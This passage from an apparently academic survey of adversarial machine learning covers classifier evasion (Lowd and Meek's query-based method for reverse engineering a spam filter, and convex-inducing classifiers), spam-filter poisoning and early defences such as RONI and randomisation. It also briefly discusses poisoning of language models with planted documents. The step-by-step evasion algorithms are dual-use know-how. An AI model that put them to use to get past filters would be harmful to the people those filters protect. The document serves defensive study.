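The analysis of this detector was an example of a wider programme. Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed that researchers specify the learning system and the attacker's constraints formally, compute the best possible attack, and derive an upper bound on the harm it can do. Kloft and Laskov later set this out in four steps, which correspond to the parts of the analysis above:

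1. Describe the learner and the attacker mathematically, including what each wants and what the attacker knows. Here, the learner keeps an average and the attacker knows it exactly.
2. State the attacker's constraints, such as a share ν of the traffic or a maximum false alarm rate.
3. Find the best attack within those constraints. Here, the attacker places every point on the boundary in the direction of the intrusion.
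4. Calculate the most the attacker can gain from it, in this case ν/(1 − ν) radii on average.

They argued that experiments alone can't establish security, because an experiment shows only what certain attacks did, and a defender also faces attacks nobody has tried. They also doubted that a single analysis could cover every attack on every learner, so each proof would have to address a specific attack on a specific learner. By their account, Dalvi and colleagues had already carried out the first and third steps for spam filters in 2004, but had not calculated a limit on the spammer's gain.

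### The cheapest message that gets through

For exploratory attacks, effort means both how much the attacker must change the input and how many test messages it takes to find a suitable change. Lowd and Meek combined the two in a problem they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

The attacker has an ideal message xᵃ, such as the spam with the best sales pitch, which the filter blocks. Changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ, so a different message x costs

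a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among all the messages the filter accepts. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, can submit any others, and learns only whether each passes. A family of classifiers is "ACRE k-learnable" if some method always finds an accepted message whose a(x) is at most k times the minimum. The number of queries must grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. This can be easier than copying the filter, because the attacker doesn't need to learn the whole boundary between blocked and accepted messages.

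No such guarantee holds for some filters. If a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker starts with the less useful one, they can find the more useful one only by luck or by trying every combination of features. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion combinations.

Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, are much easier to evade. When features can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek's method comes as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes:

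1. Change the blocked message one feature at a time until it matches the accepted one. At some point the filter's answer changes, which shows that the last feature changed has some weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the message is almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Move the feature a known distance from the boundary, and measure how far each of the others has to change to reverse the answer. The smaller the change, the greater the feature's weight.
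4. Divide each weight by the cost of changing that feature. Take the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio until the message passes.

Suppose the ideal message scores 12 points above the threshold. One feature has a weight of 4 and takes an effort of 4 per unit to change, so getting the message through by changing only that feature takes a total effort of 12. Another has a weight of 3 and takes an effort of 1 per unit, so changing only that one takes a total effort of 4. Changing both features would take more effort than changing the second alone.

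This method doesn't work for a filter that records only whether a word is present, because the attacker can change each feature only once. Even deciding whether a particular word can affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no known method does it in polynomial time in every case. Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that, if all changes count equally, an attacker can find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal message. The attacker starts from the accepted message and repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one new one, as long as the result still passes. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message accepted than some pair in the current message, so the attacker could still make a swap.

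They tried an improved version on two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or disguise words from a fixed list. The table gives medians over the runs in which the attack got started.

| Words available | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
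| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

The method never exceeded the minimum cost by more than 50%, although the theorem allows 100%. But 261,000 test messages is a lot for one spam, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. "Polynomial" describes how the number of queries grows, and a polynomial attack may still be too slow or conspicuous to use. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker found no word that mattered. Lowd and Meek noted that attackers who know something about spam filters could succeed with far fewer queries.

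### Convex regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier divides the space of inputs into two convex regions, while for the detector with a spherical boundary, only the accepted region is convex. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended Lowd and Meek's results to all classifiers where at least one of the two regions is convex. It also showed that the attacker can search directly for an accepted input close to the one they want to send, without reverse engineering the whole boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex region.

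The search is simplest when the blocked region is convex. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes it for the same kind of cost that Lowd and Meek used, a weighted sum of the changes. The attacker chooses a cost C and makes two test inputs for each feature, one that increases only that feature by as much as C allows and one that decreases it by as much as C allows. If the classifier blocks all of these inputs, convexity means that it also blocks everything between them, which includes every input with a cost of C or less, so the minimum cost must be above C. If it accepts one, the minimum cost is at most C. The attacker can then repeat the test with another value of C.

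To choose the budgets, the attacker uses a binary search on ratios. Suppose the minimum cost lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000. The first budget is the geometric mean, √(1 × 1,000), or about 32. If an input passes at that cost, the next budget is √(1 × 32), or about 5.6. Otherwise it is √(32 × 1,000), or about 178. Each step replaces the ratio between the upper and lower limits with its square root, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 32, then 5.6, 2.4 and 1.5. If G is the starting ratio and the attacker wants to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, the number of steps is

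L = log₂ [ log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε) ], rounded up

For G = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, L is 10. A classifier with 100 features has 200 directions to test, so the attacker needs at most 2,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues reduced this number somewhat by searching a few steps along one direction before checking the others. They also proved that any method needs at least 100 queries in the worst case.

If the accepted region is convex instead, an input close enough to the one the attacker intended may lie between the test directions, where all 2D inputs would miss it. The attacker then has to explore the region with a random walk, repeatedly cutting away the parts that are too far from the intended input. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is also polynomial but hardly practical, since 100 features would require on the order of ten billion queries. An attacker who knows more about the classifier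 may need far fewer queries. For instance, if the accepted region is known to be a sphere in 100 dimensions, 101 suitable points on its surface determine it completely.

The way the attacker measures cost matters even more than which region is convex. Suppose the blocked region is convex, but the cost is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal input instead of the sum of the changes. Nelson and colleagues proved that the attacker may then need at least

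[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum can take more than 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of two can take more than a million. Test inputs leave gaps between them, and in high dimensions it takes an enormous number to rule out a cheap way through every gap. An attacker who will accept slightly more than ten times the minimum cost can still use the simple search with 200 directions.

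A lower bound on queries is a worst-case result for a whole family of classifiers. It shows that some classifier in the family is very hard to evade with nearly the smallest possible change to the attack, but the one a company has deployed may be easy to evade. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, therefore seems too generous in describing such bounds as significant evidence of security. The bound on moving an average is more useful to a defender because it applies to a particular detector and to every attacker who can only add data.

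### Assumptions and modern networks

The results on evasion assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of them, and always gets a correct answer from a classifier that doesn't change. But a spammer may find it hard or impossible to write a real email with a particular combination of features. Nelson and colleagues listed several of these assumptions as open problems. A classifier that answers partly at random reveals less with each reply, but nobody had proved that this makes evasion harder. A classifier that retrains on the attacker's queries might learn to block them all, but some would resemble legitimate inputs, and learning to block those would make it block legitimate inputs too, as an availability attack does.

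Some real systems reveal more than the theory assumes. If a linear classifier with D features returns its numerical score instead of only "accepted" or "blocked", the attacker can work out all of its weights by making D + 1 queries and solving a set of linear equations.

None of these proofs covers an ordinary deep neural network. Its regions are generally not convex and may consist of many separate pieces, and Nelson and colleagues thought near-optimal evasion was probably impossible to guarantee for such regions unless the attacker could exploit the classifier's structure. The lack of a guarantee does little to protect a defender, because an attacker only needs a change that is small enough, and can use it without knowing whether a smaller one exists.

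The poisoning result doesn't carry over either, because it depends on knowing exactly how far one point can move an average, and there is no comparable formula for how one example changes the millions or billions of weights in a network. Without such a formula, researchers can't prove which attack is best, so they can't complete the third step of Laskov and Kloft's framework. For language models, they have mostly measured how many planted documents a given attack needs, which doesn't rule out a different attack that needs fewer.

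Guarantees do exist for networks used in procedures designed to make a proof possible. For example, a defender can split the training data into 50 parts by a fixed rule, train a separate network on each part, and take a majority vote. A planted example can then affect only one vote. If an input is classified as spam by 35 votes to 15, an attacker has to plant at least 10 examples to overturn the result. However, each network learns from only a fiftieth of the data. A similar method for evasion takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of an input and guarantees, with high probability, that no change below a certain size can reverse the decision. This gives a lower limit on Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost for that input, but not on the number of queries an attacker would need to find a larger change that works.

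## Defences proposed in the first literature

Proofs of security covered only a few simple learners, so researchers also proposed defences that they could test but not prove secure. Barreno and colleagues drew up the first list in 2006 and matched three defences to the attacks in their taxonomy.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Regularisation, randomisation | Regularisation, randomisation |
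| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Regularisation | Regularisation |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Information hiding, randomisation | Information hiding |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Information hiding | None listed |

Regularisation adds a penalty for complicated rules to the sum that the learner minimises:

f* = the f in F that minimises Σ loss(f(x), y) + λJ(f)

The penalty J(f) can be as simple as the sum of the squares of the rule's parameters, and λ sets its weight. The penalty makes the rule smoother, which leaves an attacker fewer irregularities to exploit. The defender can also design the penalty to pull the parameters towards values that seemed right before training. Both approaches reduce the influence of all the training data, honest data as well as the attacker's.

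SpamBayes already had such a penalty. It smooths token scores by pulling each one towards a neutral value, which Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 is a form of regularisation. In the earlier example of a token found in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spams, the neutral value had the weight of one message, and 101 attack messages raised the token's score from 0.098 to 0.674. If the neutral value had the weight of 100 messages, the score would rise only from 0.355 to 0.607. The token would then barely count as evidence of spam after the attack, but it would also have been much weaker evidence of legitimate mail before it. Support vector machines also have a built-in penalty, but *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* showed in 2012 how to poison them.

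Randomisation sets the position of the decision boundary partly at random, and information hiding keeps facts about the learner from the attacker. Barreno and colleagues warned that randomisation raises the error rate on ordinary data, and they left how much randomisation to use as an open problem.

Barreno and colleagues discussed two more defences outside the table, one of which was to detect attacks. After each round of training, the defender could run the classifier on a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby. An unusual number of misses would suggest poisoning. To catch probing, the defender could use a clustering program to look for a sudden group of inputs close to the decision boundary. They expected this to work only against naive attackers, and compared it to the arms race over port scans, which intruders use to find open connections on a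 network.

*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) described a group of classifiers for spam blogs that could detect when its performance might be declining and retrain itself without human help. This saves people a lot of labelling, but a filter that labels its own training data may learn from spam it has wrongly labelled as legitimate.

The other defence was disinformation. A defender could lead the attacker to believe that a particular intrusion was missing from the training data. If that intrusion then became more common, the defender would know that someone had acted on the false information. The deceived attacker resembles a learner with poisoned data. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues suggested sending attackers false feedback, but they still treated the idea as a possibility and did not test it.

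### Testing a message before training on it

The Berkeley group did test a defence against poisoning called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It measures what each new message does to the filter and discards those that do harm. The 2010 version worked on an inbox of about 1,000 messages:

1. Set aside 25 legitimate messages and 25 spams for calibration.
2. From the rest of the inbox, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages whose labels are known.
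3. Train SpamBayes on each training set twice, once with the candidate message and once without it.
4. Count how many legitimate messages and how many spams each version classifies correctly in the quiz, and average the change over the three pairs.
5. Measure the effect of every calibration message in the same way, to see how much an ordinary message changes the results.
6. Reject the candidate if its effect on either count is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

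Suppose the median calibration message does not change the number of legitimate messages classified correctly, and the standard deviation of the change is 1. A candidate message that lowers the number by 2 goes into the training data, but one that lowers it by 4 does not.

The training sets are small so that a single message has a visible effect. One attack message among 101 makes up about the same share of the data as the whole attack does in the full inbox. In the first trial, in 2008, Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and test sets of 50. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those numbers would have separated the two groups perfectly.

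The larger test in 2010 gave the same result for dictionary attacks. RONI rejected every attack message, whichever word list the attacker used. The filter then recognised 95% of legitimate mail, compared with between 4.6% and 66% without RONI.

RONI also rejected about 3% of non-attack messages. On an inbox with no attack, this lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggested that some non-attack messages harm the filter's performance more than they help it, perhaps because they resemble attack messages.

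RONI rejected only 7% of the messages in focused attacks when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's tokens, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Despite RONI, the filter failed to classify most target emails as legitimate when the attacker had guessed 30% or more of their tokens.

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Target classified as ham without RONI | Target classified as ham with RONI |
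|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

This defence probably misses focused attacks because each one harms a single future email, and the test set may contain nothing like it. A defender could add similar emails to the test set, such as last year's bids, but would first have to guess which emails an attacker might want to block.

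RONI also tests messages one at a time, so it would probably miss an attack in which each message does very little harm but the damage adds up. It may reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam because they differ from the old kind, which would slow learning. RONI increased training time about a hundredfold. Barreno and colleagues said that their code was not optimised and that the tests could run in parallel, but they left open whether RONI's benefits justified the extra training time in practice.

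The O'Reilly article on attacks against models still lists RONI among the defences for practitioners. Its weakness against targeted attacks matters more now, because many poisoning attacks aim at a single input. Xu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, for instance, used altered training images with correct labels to change the classification of one chosen photograph. A test of average accuracy would probably not have rejected those images. RONI is also far too slow for large language models, since nobody can train one twice for every candidate document. Developers mostly filter training text with rules and classifiers that examine each document, rather than by measuring its effect on the model.

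### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence in 2008, which let the poisoned messages into the training data and adjusted the filter's thresholds afterwards. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. If it added 0.3 to every score, a legitimate message might go from 0.1 to 0.4 and a spam message from 0.6 to 0.9, and a higher threshold would separate them as well as before.

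To find the new thresholds, the defender trains SpamBayes on half of the training messages and scores the other half. For any threshold t, let

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

g(t) is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of t, and it rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The defender puts the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95, or uses 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower "unsure" range.

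With these thresholds, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam in the dictionary attacks, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the inbox. This would help the spammer, because the user would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand.

The defence is based on the assumption that the attack keeps messages in the same order by score. But a dictionary attack raises the scores of rare tokens much more than those of common ones, so a legitimate message with unusual words can end up scoring higher than an ordinary spam message, and no pair of thresholds can restore the original order. Nelson and colleagues intended to explore other settings, but the 2010 case study tested only RONI.

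### Limiting what a few examples can do

Robust statistics is a branch of statistics that develops methods that a small share of bad data cannot ruin. Barreno and colleagues recommended it in 2010 as a way to strengthen the learner itself, so that the defender doesn't have to find the bad examples.

The usual illustration compares the mean with the median. Suppose nine genuine measurements are 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and an attacker adds some measurements of 1,000.

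| Planted values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 107 | 8 |
| 4 | 313 | 9 |
| 8 | 475 | 10 |
| 9 | 504 | 505 |

An attacker can move the mean as far as they like by planting a single value, but the median stays within the range of the honest data until the attacker supplies half of all the values. Statisticians call the share of bad data at which a method fails its breakdown point, which is zero for the mean and one half for the median. They also use an influence function, which describes how much a small amount of contamination changes the result depending on where the contamination lies. A planted value's influence on the mean grows without limit as the value gets larger, while its influence on the median is bounded.

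Barreno and colleagues cited two results that made these ideas more relevant to security. In 2004, David Wagner showed that common ways of combining readings from a sensor network, including the mean, were not robust, and he identified replacements. The same year, Andreas Christmann and Ingo Steinwart found that certain loss functions, with suitable regularisation, give classifiers a bounded influence function.

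An attacker can still make small changes to an estimate that has a high breakdown point. In the table, eight planted values raise the median from 8 to 10, which might be enough for an intruder just outside a detector's boundary. The median also does not suit every learner. SpamBayes uses the share of messages that contain a token, which is an average of ones and zeros, so the attacker plants only ordinary values. The median would be 0 for any token that occurs in less than half of the messages, and using it would discard nearly all the filter's evidence.

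Differential privacy also limits the influence of a single training record, but its guarantee against poisoning weakens quickly as the number of planted records grows. In VaultGemma, a language model Google trained with differential privacy and released in 2025, one planted sequence of text can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about e², or 7.4. For ten planted sequences the limit is about e²⁰, or 485 million, which rules out almost nothing. The training may still resist some attacks better than this limit guarantees.

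### Training for the loss of the best features

The defender can try to counter exploratory attacks by making the trained classifier harder to evade. Suppose two filters look for the same five words and block any message whose total weight is above 5. The first gives one word a weight of 6 and each of the others a weight of 1. The second gives each word a weight of 2. A spam with all five words scores 10 on both. The spammer can get it past the first filter by disguising only the word with weight 6, which lowers the score to 4, but has to disguise three words to get it past the second.

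Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built this concern into the training of a support vector machine. They had dead camera pixels in mind as well as spammers, and assumed that up to K features of any example might disappear after training. An ordinary support vector machine gives each training example a loss of [1 − m]₊, where m is how far the score lies on the correct side of the boundary and the plus sign means that negative results count as zero. Globerson and Roweis replaced this with the loss after the worst possible deletion:

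[1 − m + s]₊

Here s is the total contribution of the K features that help most to classify that example correctly. With K = 1, both filters have m = 5 for the five-word spam. For the first filter, s is 6, so the loss is 2. For the second, s is 2, so the loss is 0, and training would favour the second filter.

The learner looks for the weights that minimise

½ · (sum of the squared weights) + C · Σ [1 − m + s]₊

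where C is again the weight of the penalty for errors. This has the form of a game in which the defender chooses the weights and an imaginary opponent then deletes the most useful features of each example. Globerson and Roweis proved that the whole game reduces to a single quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The program is much larger than the usual one, however. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 words, it has on the order of a million variables instead of about 2,000, and that was roughly the largest size they considered feasible.

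They first tried the method on artificial data with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test examples, an ordinary support vector machine's error rate rose, while the new method's stayed roughly constant. They then took 12 pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, trained on 50 images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. The new method lost less accuracy than the ordinary machine.

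For spam, they used two collections, one of 4,601 emails described by 57 features and one of 5,000 emails from an author's own mailbox described by 185 features. They trained on only 50 messages each time. On the first collection, the new method did better than the ordinary one even when no features were deleted, perhaps because the ordinary method had fitted its few training examples too closely. On the second, the new method did better until about 20 features were missing. After that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

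These tests were easier than the situation the method was designed for. The pixels were deleted at random, whereas a spammer would choose which words to disguise. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best value of K was only 25, because random deletion does less harm than the worst case. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using held-out examples with the same amount of deletion as the test. The comparison was fair, since they gave the ordinary support vector machine the same held-out data, but a real defender would have to guess how strong the attack would be, while theirs knew roughly. The method also covers only deletion, so it doesn't address a spammer who leaves the suspicious words in place and adds innocent ones.

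Later researchers often deleted features at random during training, a technique called blankout or dropout. This makes training simpler but gives up protection against the worst case. Adversarial training keeps the worst-case approach by training a neural network on inputs that a simulated attacker has altered to cause as much error as possible. This attacker usually changes pixels or words within a fixed limit instead of deleting them. Nobody can solve the resulting game exactly, so the network learns to resist only the attacks that the simulation finds.

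### Spreading the weight evenly

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, addressed the difference between the two five-word filters. They proposed keeping a linear classifier's weights as even as possible, so that an attacker has to change more features. One of their methods trains many classifiers, each on a random selection of the features, and averages the weights. Some of the classifiers are trained without the most predictive words and have to rely on the others, which then get more weight in the average.

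Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, recognised this as nearly the same as the random subspace method, an established way to improve accuracy. They compared it with bagging, which gives each classifier a random sample of the training messages instead of the features. To measure evenness they sorted the n weights by size, ignoring signs, and let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. Then

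E = 2/(n − 1) · [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when a single feature has all the weight. The first five-word filter has an E of 0.5 and the second an E of 1.

The experiments used a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007. One group of filters used 20,000 words as features, and another set the weights for 549 of SpamAssassin's hand-written rules. The table gives the results for support vector machines without an attack. The third column gives the average share of spam caught as the share of legitimate mail blocked goes from 0 to 10%.

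| Features | How the weights were set | Spam caught | Evenness (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | One classifier | 99.3% | 0.233 |
| Words | Average of 20, each with 30% of the messages | 99.7% | 0.274 |
| Words | Average of 20, each with 30% of the features | 99.2% | 0.251 |
| SpamAssassin rules | One classifier | 98.3% | 0.147 |
| SpamAssassin rules | Average of 20, each with 30% of the messages | 98.4% | 0.143 |
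| SpamAssassin rules | Average of 20, each with 30% of the features | 96.8% | 0.434 |
| SpamAssassin rules | Tuned by SpamAssassin's developers | 97.4% | 0.601 |

In attacks simulated by Biggio and colleagues, filters with more even weights mostly held up better. For the word filters, bagging always helped against an attacker with complete knowledge. The random subspace method never helped the word filter that used a support vector machine, although it made the weights slightly more even in some settings. For SpamAssassin, the random subspace method worked better than bagging. Only nine of SpamAssassin's rules, all based on its built-in text classifier, were highly informative, and the random subspace method left them out of some training runs, which forced the learner to use the other rules.

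SpamAssassin's developers adjusted the weights by hand because they didn't trust the learned ones to withstand spammers. Their weights were by far the most even, but with them the filter caught less spam than a single classifier did when nobody was attacking, as the last row of the table shows. That seems a reasonable trade for a filter that spammers can download and study.

Averaging gave the word filters only modest protection. An attacker who knew the weights of a logistic regression filter, another kind of linear classifier, could reduce the average share of spam caught to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per message, whether the filter was single or averaged. An attacker with only a rough idea of which words mattered had to change more than 60, and one with no idea had to change more than 400.

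Evenly spread weights also help only if the attack is hard because of the number of features that must be changed. If an attacker can instead reduce every feature by a tenth of its value, the five-word spam loses one point on both filters, because their weights have the same total. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* later used this connection between attacks and penalties, and showed that a regulariser suited to the expected attack can greatly improve a linear classifier's security. Its approach was meant to require no more computation for training than usual, because complexity and poor scaling had kept people from adopting earlier methods that modelled the attacker.

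### Several classifiers, or a random one

Many researchers also believed that combining classifiers would improve security for the simpler reason that an attacker would have to fool several of them. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that nobody had given clear evidence for this. There was some evidence against it, since faking only one physical trait could get an attacker past identity checks that combine several. If a system adds up the scores for a face and a fingerprint, for example, a very good fake fingerprint can make up for a poor match on the face.

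In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), Biggio, Fumera and Roli had earlier tested a different use of multiple classifiers, in which a filter chose its decision boundary at random from several possibilities. They used Dalvi and colleagues' model, in which a spammer weighs the gain from getting a message through against the cost of changing it.

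One of their examples shows how the uncertainty helps. A delivered spam is worth 5 to the spammer, and altering it costs 3 to get past boundary 1 or 6 to get past boundary 2. A spammer who knows the filter is using boundary 1 will alter the message and gain 2, while one who knows it is using boundary 2 will leave the message alone. If the two boundaries are equally likely, the change that costs 3 succeeds half the time and brings in 2.5 on average, for an average loss of 0.5. The change that costs 6 always succeeds but loses 1. The spammer therefore leaves the message unaltered, and the filter blocks it even when using the weaker boundary.

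They trained 100 sets of weights for SpamAssassin's 619 rules, each set on a random sample of 1,000 emails, and tested them on 55,419 other emails. The spammer knew all 100 sets and could lower any rule's score, with the effort counted as the size of the reduction.

| Situation | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| Spammer alters nothing | 0.97% |
| Spammer knows which set of weights is in use | 19.55% |
| Spammer knows only that all 100 are equally likely | 11.21% |

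Randomisation prevented a little under half of the damage. The filter blocked 0.69% of legitimate mail in all three cases, because the spammer altered only spam. SpamAssassin's default weights blocked 0.15% of legitimate mail but missed 9.78% of unaltered spam.

Two years later, Biggio and colleagues called the assumptions of Dalvi and colleagues' model unrealistic and said that their own studies based on it had not led to clear conclusions. One of those studies, *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), examined whether a group of classifiers becomes harder to evade when more are added.

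A patient attacker can also overcome randomisation by trying repeatedly. If the filter chooses one set of weights and keeps it, the attacker can send test messages to find out which. If it chooses new weights for every message, the attacker can send copies of the same spam until one passes. If the choices are independent, a spam with a 50% chance of passing has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. The 2006 table listed randomisation as a defence only against targeted attacks, because a small shift in the boundary is more likely to disrupt them, but even against these it is weak if the attacker can try again. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that randomisation makes information harder for an attacker to get but doesn't, in principle, reduce how much is available, and that it would suit few situations.

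Randomness can be more useful when an attack has to pass several random checks at once. Anagram, an intrusion detector that Ke Wang, Janak Parekh and Salvatore Stolfo described in 2006, picks random pieces of each network packet and tests them separately. An intruder must make each piece look like normal traffic, as well as the whole packet, without knowing which pieces the detector will pick.

Researchers were still developing both ideas years later. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems*, combined classifiers that separate spam from legitimate mail with others that learn only what one class looks like. This draws a tighter boundary around legitimate messages, so an altered spam message has to resemble them more closely to pass. Biggio, Pillai and Roli (2017), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, returned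 to randomisation with a game in which both attacker and defender can randomise, since malware authors already use random strings to hide their code. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) found that most existing defences were still deterministic.

Both ideas also appear in the guarantees for neural networks described earlier, which depend on a vote. When the vote is over randomly altered copies of an input, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the classifier generates the copies, because a small change to the input cannot overturn a large enough majority.

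## Testing a classifier by simulating its attacker

The tests of these early defences are hard to compare because each group chose its own attack. Globerson and Roweis deleted pixels at random, for example, while Biggio, Fumera and Roli gave their spammer complete knowledge of a filter's weights. Those three, who worked at the University of Cagliari in Italy, later proposed a common procedure. A classifier's designer states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, simulates the best attack that fits this description, and measures how far performance falls as the attack gets stronger.

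### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) describe the usual contest between attackers and designers as a reactive arms race. A spammer writes "che4p" to get past a filter that blocks "cheap", the designer retrains the filter on the new spam, and the spammer looks for another trick.

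Image spam went through several such rounds. In the mid-2000s spammers began putting their text in attached pictures, where word-based filters couldn't read it. Designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with stored signatures of known spam pictures. Spammers then added random noise to each picture, which defeated both, and researchers trained classifiers on visual features. The volume of image spam fell after 2007, but it is unclear how much the classifiers contributed, because pictures also took spammers more time to generate and more bandwidth to send than text.

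In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates the most likely attacks before releasing the classifier, fixes the weaknesses they expose, and repeats the process. Real attackers may still think of something the designer did not, but each new attack should take them more time and skill, so the designer has to intervene less often.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, disputed the conventional view that anticipating attacks is always better than reacting to them. They considered a company's head of security, whose fixed budget is too small to cover every weak point. Their model is a map of the steps an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to a customer database. In each round, the defender divides a budget B among the steps. The attacker, who knows the division, chooses a path and collects a reward for each system reached.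 Each step on the path costs the attacker d/w, where d is the amount the defender has spent on that step and w measures how hard it is to defend.

The reactive defender in this model spends nothing on a step until an attacker has used it. After every attack, the defender shifts money towards the steps on the attacker's path, especially those that are cheap to defend. The shift takes the whole history of attacks into account, so the defender doesn't move the entire budget to wherever the last attack happened. Barth and colleagues compared this strategy with the best fixed division of the budget, chosen by someone with complete knowledge of the system. They proved that the attacker's average profit per round is higher against the reactive defender by at most

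B · √(ln E / 2T) + B · (ln E + v) / T

Here E is the number of possible steps, T is the number of rounds and v is the average of 1/w. With 100 possible steps, each with w = 1, the difference is at most 5.4% of the budget after 1,000 rounds and 1.6% after 10,000.

A reactive defender can also do better than one who plans ahead with wrong or missing information. Suppose a company has ten databases that are equally hard to defend, a budget of 10, and no idea which database attackers want. A planner would spend 1 on each, so if an attacker wants one particular database, each attack costs 1. Against a reactive defender, the first attack costs nothing, but the defender then moves the whole budget to the attacked database, and every later attack costs 10.

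The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- No single attack is catastrophic, so there is always a next round.
- The defender can move money from one step to another without penalty.
- The defender sees which path each attack took.
- The rival planner keeps to one division of the budget, or changes it only a fixed number of times.

Spam fits the first assumption well, since one unwanted message does little harm, but an intrusion that destroys a company's records does not. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive security is unsuited to such attacks. The third assumption fails for the narrowly aimed attacks described earlier, such as blocking a single contract bid, which the victim may never notice. The model also assumes that spending more to defend a step always makes that step harder for the attacker, but retraining a filter on "che4p" may not make the next misspelling any harder.

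The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) argues for using both, because design decisions affect how easily a classifier recovers from a later attack. It proposes measuring recovery time as well as accuracy. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing defences as reactive and suggests training them continuously on new attacks. This is close to what Barth and colleagues recommended, but it needs a lot of computing power.

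### Describing the attacker

To simulate an attack, a designer first has to describe the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; published in a journal in April 2014) divides this description into three parts.

| Part | What the designer specifies |
|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the attacker wants to violate integrity, availability or privacy, and how narrowly the attack is aimed |
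| Knowledge | How much the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier's parameters, and what feedback the classifier gives |
| Capability | Whether the attacker can influence training data or only later inputs, whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and by how much |

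The designer takes the attacker's goal from the taxonomy and writes it as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. Choosing an attack then becomes an optimisation problem, subject to the limits on the attacker's knowledge and capability.

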